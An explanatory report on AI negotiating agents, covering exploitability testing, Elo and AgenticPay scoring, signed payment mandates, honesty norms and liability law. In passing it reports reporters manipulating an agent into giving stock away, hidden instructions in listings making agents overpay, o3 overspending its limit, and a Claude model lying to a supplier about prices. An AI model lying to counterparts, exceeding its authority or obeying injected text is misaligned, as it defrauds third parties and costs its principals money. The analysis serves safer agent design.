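In rock, paper, scissors played for $1 a round, the equilibrium payoff is zero. If a program plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is to play paper every round, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. The program's exploitability is the 25 cents a round it loses on average to this response. A program that chooses all three equally often has an exploitability of zero.

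An ordinary tournament could rank these two programs the wrong way round. If most entrants play scissors, the program that favours rock wins 25 cents a round from them, while the unexploitable program only breaks even. The program that favours rock would then rank higher, even though an opponent that noticed this preference could exploit it.

Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a language-model negotiator in this way, because that would mean searching every message an opponent could send. Testers can only look for good attacks, and the true figure is at least as high as the worst loss they find. The Wall Street Journal reporters did this when they talked Claudius into giving its stock away. Failing to find a good attack is only weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit, since the next attacker may be more inventive.

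In mixed-motive games, even the definition is less clear. The tent game's three equilibria are each worth a different amount to the buyer, so it is unclear which to use as the starting point. The counterpart in a bargain is also trying to make money, so its best response may not be the one that hurts the agent most. A more practical measure for a company might be the worst price that a skilled, well-paid tester can get from its agent in a fixed number of tries.

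### Elo ratings

Many public leaderboards reduce a set of contests to one number per player. The best-known method comes from the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised it for chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. After the game, A's rating changes by

K(S − E),

where S is the actual score and K sets how fast ratings move. A player rated 1,600 should score 76% against one rated 1,400. With K at 20, winning adds only 4.8 points, because everyone expected it, and losing costs 15.2.

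Elo works well when players can be ranked in a single order, so that a player who beats strong opponents also beats weak ones, but it can't represent a cycle. If A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% and C beats A 80%, equal numbers of games between each pair should give all three roughly the same rating. The formula then predicts an even contest in every pairing, when one player actually wins 80% of the games. If the organisers add more copies of B, A's rating rises even though A hasn't changed.

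Counting wins is also a bad way to judge negotiators. Suppose two agents each negotiate ten sales of a desk, with $40 of surplus in each. The first closes all ten deals but gets only 45% of the surplus, so it "loses" every time and earns $180. The second closes three deals with 70% of the surplus and walks away from the rest, so it wins three times, draws seven times and earns $84. The second agent would have a much higher rating, though most people would rather employ the first.

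Publishing the results for every pair of models avoids much of this. A company could then give more weight to the opponents it expects to meet. For example, if its customers mostly use one model, it would look mainly at the results against that model.

### AgenticPay

*AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) is a benchmark in which models bargain with copies of themselves and with each other. Its 111 buying and selling tasks range from used phones to the purchase of a business, and involve either one buyer and one seller or several of each. Both sides have secret price limits and up to 20 rounds to agree. AgenticPay gives every model the same instructions, whereas the MIT-led competition compared people's instructions for negotiating agents.

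A buyer who makes a deal in round *t* scores

0.99^(t − 1) × (30 + 55r + 15),

where *r* is the buyer's share of the surplus. The 30 points are for reaching a deal and the 15 for efficiency. The seller's score uses the seller's share instead. A third, overall score replaces *r* with four times the product of the two shares, which is highest when they split the surplus evenly.

If the two desk agents agree on $90 in round four, the buyer gets a quarter of the surplus and scores 57.0, while the seller scores 83.7. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged similar scores against other models, with 57.6 as a buyer and 83.6 as a seller.

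| Model | As seller, with a copy of itself | As seller, with other models | As buyer, with a copy of itself | As buyer, with other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.1 | 83.6 | 63.5 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.3 | 84.5 | 61.1 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 58.5 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.9 | 82.4 | 47.6 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3 | 59.2 | 25.2 | 52.7 |

The models' rankings change with their opponents. GPT-5.2 ranks first as a seller when each model bargains with itself, but fourth when the models bargain with each other, behind the much smaller Qwen3-14B. Llama-3.1-8B is the worst buyer when bargaining with itself, but overtakes Qwen when bargaining with other models.

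Part of the change comes from the tasks. The scores against copies cover all 111 tasks, while the mixed pairings use only the simplest kind, with one buyer, one seller and one product. But the partner seems to matter too. In 13 of these simple tasks, Llama reached a deal with its own copy 6 times, or 46%, compared with 87.5% of the time with other models. Its low score against itself seems to come from two poor negotiators failing to close deals. In nearly half of its failed negotiations across all the tasks, the two sides came within $5 of each other and still didn't agree.

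There is little evidence on the mixed pairings. A rate of 87.5% is seven out of eight, and each model would play eight games if it met each of the other four once as buyer and once as seller. Liu and colleagues also ran each task only once per model.

A more basic weakness for anyone choosing an agent is that the scoring rewards deals that gain the buyer nothing. A buyer who pays the full $100 limit for the desk in the first round scores 45 points, while one who fails to reach a deal scores about −2.6, though neither gains anything. An agent trained to do well on this test would learn to accept almost any deal within its limit. The three leading models reached an agreement in every task, so we can't tell from their scores whether they would have walked away from a seller whose lowest price was above their limit.

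## Authority, honesty and liability when an agent makes the deal

A company that has chosen a negotiating agent still has to decide what the agent may agree to on its own. The buyer of the second-hand desk might tell an agent to pay at most $100, buy only that desk, and not reveal that the buyer needs it by Friday. These limits on price, goods and disclosure define the agent's authority, which is what it may do in its principal's name.

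### Limits inside and outside the prompt

The easiest way to set limits is to write them into the prompt, as Anthropic did in Project Deal, where nobody approved the deals afterwards. But the model then has to obey them every time. OpenAI's o3 overspent in 2.7% of the purchases that Zhu and colleagues simulated. The chance that such an agent would overspend at least once in 50 similar purchases is

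1 − 0.973⁵⁰ = 75%.

Even a model that follows instructions could misread the spending limit. "Up to $100" doesn't specify whether delivery is included, so it's unclear whether the agent may buy a $95 desk that costs $15 to deliver. A hidden instruction in a listing could also make the model act as if its principal had raised the limit.

An ordinary program outside the model can block any order above $100 or for the wrong item, regardless of what the model outputs. Disclosure is harder to control because a filter that looks for the number 100 may miss "my client could stretch a little further". Once the seller has read a secret, the disclosure can't be undone.

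The business that receives an agent's order can also run checks. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, recommends that the business confirm who operates the agent, check that the user's permission covers this exact action, and apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh request for confirmation. It needs these limits because some agents work through the customer's ordinary browser and show no credentials. The limits also still work if someone has hijacked the agent, which may then ignore its instructions.

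### One purchase through a signed mandate

Payment companies are building such checks into the payment itself. Google announced one open standard, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, is taking over its development.

AP2 uses mandates, which are digital permissions signed with a key that only the signer holds. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, while a closed mandate approves one particular purchase. Both kinds consist of a checkout mandate and a payment mandate. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the checkout mandate protects the business by proving what the buyer agreed to, and the payment mandate protects the buyer's funds.

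The sample purchase in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a pair of gold sneakers for $199. Suppose the buyer also sets a ceiling of $200 and then leaves the agent to shop alone. Under the procedure in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase takes seven steps:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates. They name the sneakers, a quantity of one, the permitted shop and the $200 ceiling.
2. A screen run by ordinary code, which the model can't alter, shows these limits to the buyer. The buyer approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the code signs them. In the sample, the permission lasts one hour.
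3. The agent fills a cart. The shop signs an offer that states the price, the shipping terms and a 30-day return policy.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. They contain a hash of the shop's offer, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. In the sample, the agent does this 19 seconds after the buyer's approval.
5. The buyer's digital wallet checks the payment against the ceiling and issues a token, a stand-in for the card number that works only for this purchase.
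6. The shop checks that the goods match the buyer's limits, then charges the token through its payment processor.
7. The shop and the processor send back signed receipts.

If the shop raised the price to $210, the wallet would reject the payment. The protection against wrong goods is weaker, because the shop that checks the goods also profits from the sale. A dishonest shop could skip the check, although the signed record would then be evidence against it.

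AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the agent as "a potential attacker", so the protocol doesn't depend on the model behaving well. But the buyer still has to read the approval screen, because the agent writes the mandate. If the agent has misunderstood the request, the buyer may sign a mandate for something they didn't ask for.

Card companies are working on similar controls. Mastercard wants shopping agents to pay with tokenised versions of their users' existing cards, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). PYMNTS's *PayPal Sets Virtual Card Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that PayPal's terms for a new type of agent payment took effect on 23 November. Sataua's *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (2026) describes consumers as hesitant to let agents spend their money.

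### A signed limit can also be a bargaining move

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that negotiators can gain by limiting their own options. Suppose the desk buyer, who would pay up to $100, signs a mandate for at most $70 and has the agent show it to the seller, whose minimum is $60. If the seller believes the limit is final, the seller must either accept $70 or less or lose the sale. If they trade, the buyer keeps at least $30 of the $40 surplus.

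The trick fails if both sides use it. A seller's agent with a signed minimum of $90 could not reach a deal with this buyer's agent, even though any price from $60 to $100 would suit both principals. The buyer's signed limit is also only partly believable, because the buyer can sign a new mandate in a minute.

AP2 normally hides the customer's ceiling from the shop during the negotiation. The ceiling is in the payment mandate, which goes to the wallet, and the agent must reveal only the details that each check requires. But AP2 lets one company play several roles, so a shop that also supplied the wallet could learn a regular customer's ceiling and use it in the next negotiation.

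### What an agent owes the other side

An assistant that summarises a report mainly serves its user, but a negotiating agent also talks to someone whose interests it doesn't represent and who may lose money by believing it.

Human lawyers have long faced the question of how honest to be when negotiating for someone else. The American Bar Association's model rules, which states have adopted in various forms, forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. A lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer facts that help the other side, unless silence would assist a fraud. The rules' official commentary says that people don't ordinarily treat estimates of value, or statements about what settlement a client would accept, as statements of material fact.

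A lawyer selling the desk could therefore stay silent about the $60 minimum and could probably say "my client won't take less than $85". The lawyer couldn't call a chipboard desk solid oak. Inventing a rival offer is also risky, because that is a claim about something that happened. In 1952 the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had allegedly made up a higher rival offer. By the same reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 went beyond an ordinary bluff when it lied to a Vending-Bench supplier about what it was paying for soda.

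Estate agents have similar duties. The code of the National Association of Realtors, the main American trade body, puts the client's interests first but requires honesty towards everyone. It also forbids members from concealing relevant facts about a property, so an estate agent may withhold less than a lawyer.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which it uses in training, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. It also says that Claude should basically never lie, which, read literally, would forbid even the $85 bluff. The lies to suppliers in Vending-Bench came after Anthropic published the constitution, so a written rule does not guarantee honest bargaining.

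#### The talks with law firms

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers fight for a client while still respecting a fair outcome. The report, which Colliander (2026) summarises in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking. One idea was for users to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

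Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how to make it suspicious of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Frequent checks reduce the risk of an unwanted deal, but they slow the bargaining and bring back the work the user wanted to avoid. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), another account of the report, adds that the company was studying "negotiation norms" for dealings between models and declined to comment. Neither account describes any rules Anthropic has adopted.

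#### Loyalty or fairness

The case for full loyalty to the user is that the other side can have an agent too. If the desk seller's agent could get $90 but settles for $80 because an even split seems fair, it has given away $10 of the seller's money without asking. Users would have good reason to avoid such an agent, and if only one developer imposed fairness, it might lose customers to the others.

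An agent's loyalty to its principal can't justify breaking the law. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that agrees with other buyers' agents to cap what they pay suppliers. Such an agreement may benefit the agent's principal, but it raises the competition-law problem of explicit collusion.

The case for duties to the other side is strongest when that side is a person with no agent, or with a much weaker one. A company whose models represent both parties also has a reason to care about the total result. And lies can destroy trades that would have benefited honest people. Say a buyer values an oak desk at $100 and a chipboard one at $50, and can't tell them apart. If half of all "solid oak" claims are false, the desk is worth

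0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = $75

to the buyer on average. An honest seller who needs $80 for a real oak desk can't sell it, although the buyer would gladly have paid that much.

This argument supports requiring agents to be honest about the goods, which is much less demanding than requiring them to split the surplus equally. An agent can describe the desk accurately and still hold out for $95. The lawyers' rules follow roughly this compromise, and it seems a sensible default for agents. A ban on all bluffing would need to apply to every agent, because otherwise those that followed it would lose money to those that didn't.

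Anthropic tested a stronger form of consideration in a September 2026 experiment in which 201 of its employees sent agents to swap books. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to help everyone get a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Anthropic's cheapest model with the stronger Opus produced a gain six times as large. Some cooperative agents took books that their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. The cooperative agents gave up little here, but the participants were colleagues giving away books, and the result could be very different in a salary negotiation.

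### When an automated deal binds

American law already recognises contracts made by software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the terms. Its commentary anticipated programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically". A federal law from 2000 also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Anthropic was therefore wrong on this basic point when it wrote in its report on Project Deal that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that trade on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", as *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* recounts.

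The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It lets the parties to a contract agree on how to decide who an automated system's actions are attributed to. If they have no such agreement, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

These rules don't fully settle what happens when an agent exceeds its instructions. A human agent can still bind the principal through *apparent authority* if the principal's own conduct gave the other side good reason to believe the agent had permission. Under an influential summary of American agency law, a computer program can't legally be an agent because it isn't a person. Courts are more likely to treat software as its user's tool, as the Ninth Circuit did with Perplexity's shopping assistant.

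In the earlier simulation, an agent with a $500 budget paid $900 for an iPhone. Either approach would probably bind the buyer, because the shop saw a valid order and had no way of knowing about the budget. The answer could change if the shop had received a signed mandate limiting the purchase to $500, since it could then hardly claim to have believed that $900 was acceptable.

An agent can make a bad purchase without exceeding its authority. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user a duplicate of a snowboard they already owned. *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* suggests this arguably went beyond the agent's mandate. Unless the instructions ruled out duplicates, however, it looks more like poor judgment within the mandate, and the principal normally bears the consequences of that.

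### Bitcoin at 250 times the market price

The leading case on mistakes between trading programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with a program that set its own prices. When the program lacked market data, it defaulted to a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

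In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update a program that placed orders on its exchange, and most of the orders disappeared. The exchange's software then wrongly classed two customers who had traded with borrowed money as short of collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at whatever price was on offer. The only offers left were B2C2's fallback offers, so B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin.

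Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. But programs had made the trades, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority asked whether the programmer who had written the fallback price knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They found that he didn't, and B2C2 won four to one. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have undone them.

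The majority's test works for a program that always does the same thing with the same input, but it is much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote the price the model offered. UNCITRAL's model law would instead stop a party from relying on an automated action that the other side couldn't reasonably have expected, if the party knew or should have known that the other side didn't expect it. Under that rule, a buyer who got a $60 desk for 60 cents would probably have to give it back.

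Language models may also leave better evidence than B2C2's program did. If the buyer's agent wrote in its private reasoning that 60 cents must be a typing error, the seller could try to use that note to show that the buyer knew about the mistake. Courts have not settled whether a model's reasoning counts as the buyer's own knowledge.

Under the 1999 American statute, a customer who types 100 instead of 10 when ordering through a shop's software can cancel if the software gave no chance to correct the error and the customer acts promptly. This rule covers errors made by individuals, so it wouldn't obviously help someone whose agent made the same mistake.

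### Who pays

| What went wrong | Who probably pays first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot misstates the refund policy | The shop | It is responsible for information it gives customers |
| A buyer's agent ignores a budget that the shop couldn't see | The buyer | The order looked valid |
| A shop charges for goods outside a signed mandate it received | The shop | The record shows what the buyer allowed |
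| A seller uses a hidden instruction to make an agent overpay | The seller, if the buyer can find and sue them | This is likely to be fraud |

The best-known chatbot case is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which contradicted another page of the same website. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

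Britain's Competition and Markets Authority took the same view in its 2026 guidance for businesses. A firm is responsible for its AI agent much as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. The authority can fine firms up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. A California law in force since January 2026 stops companies that developed or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

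These rules do more for a customer misled by a shop's agent than for one whose own agent overspends. Under American debit-card rules, a payment usually doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card details to the person who made it and hadn't yet told the bank to stop that person's payments. Liability for credit-card payments also depends on whether the user of the card had apparent authority. Lawmakers wrote both sets of rules with people who borrow cards in mind, so it is uncertain how they apply to software.

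A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Signed mandates would supply the missing record. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests that a card network could compare the signed checkout mandate with the customer's complaint. But AP2 only supplies evidence, and the network still has to decide who bears the loss.

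A principal can normally recover losses from a human agent who disobeyed instructions. Software has no money, so the user would have to seek compensation from its developer, whose terms of service usually limit such claims. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for losses from a bad bargain.

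### Recording the legal terms

A dispute about an agent's purchase may also depend on terms that no person read. Online shops usually rely on customers clicking to accept their conditions, but an agent may buy through a channel that has no page for doing so. In the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, its president, Bridget McCormack, describes a proposed remedy called the Legal Context Protocol. The association is developing it with Integra Ledger, a blockchain company.

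A business would publish its legal terms at a known location where agents could find and verify them. The system would store a hash of the terms with the payment. If the business later claimed that its returns policy was 14 days when it had been 30, the altered document would not match the hash.

The protocol is deliberately narrow, and the association says it doesn't solve model mistakes or problems of agent authority. It can be used to prove which terms applied to a sale on a given day, but a court might still have to decide whether showing terms to an agent counts as showing them to its user. That could matter a lot if the terms require the user to go to arbitration instead of suing. The association is a non-profit, but it provides arbitration services, so it has an interest in the answer.

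### Rules that are still missing

Anthropic's claim is more accurate about the duties of those who supply agents and those who deal with them. In *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, Kern (2026) raises the problem of a car dealer that restricts what a shopper's agent can see. Businesses can generally choose whom they deal with, subject to laws against discrimination, and no general rule requires them to give an agent the same prices or service as a person.

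A company that sells a negotiating agent has no standard duty of loyalty like a lawyer's. Unless its contract or consumer law forbids it, the company might take commission from sellers while claiming to find its users the best deal. A human professional in that position would often have to disclose the conflict of interest.

Anthropic's researchers compare agents with American stockbrokers, who must pass licensing exams and seek the best available price for clients. According to Colliander, they suggest agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

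The book experiment in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) suggests how hard that second test could be. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their users, and a certificate that tested only bargaining skill would miss this.
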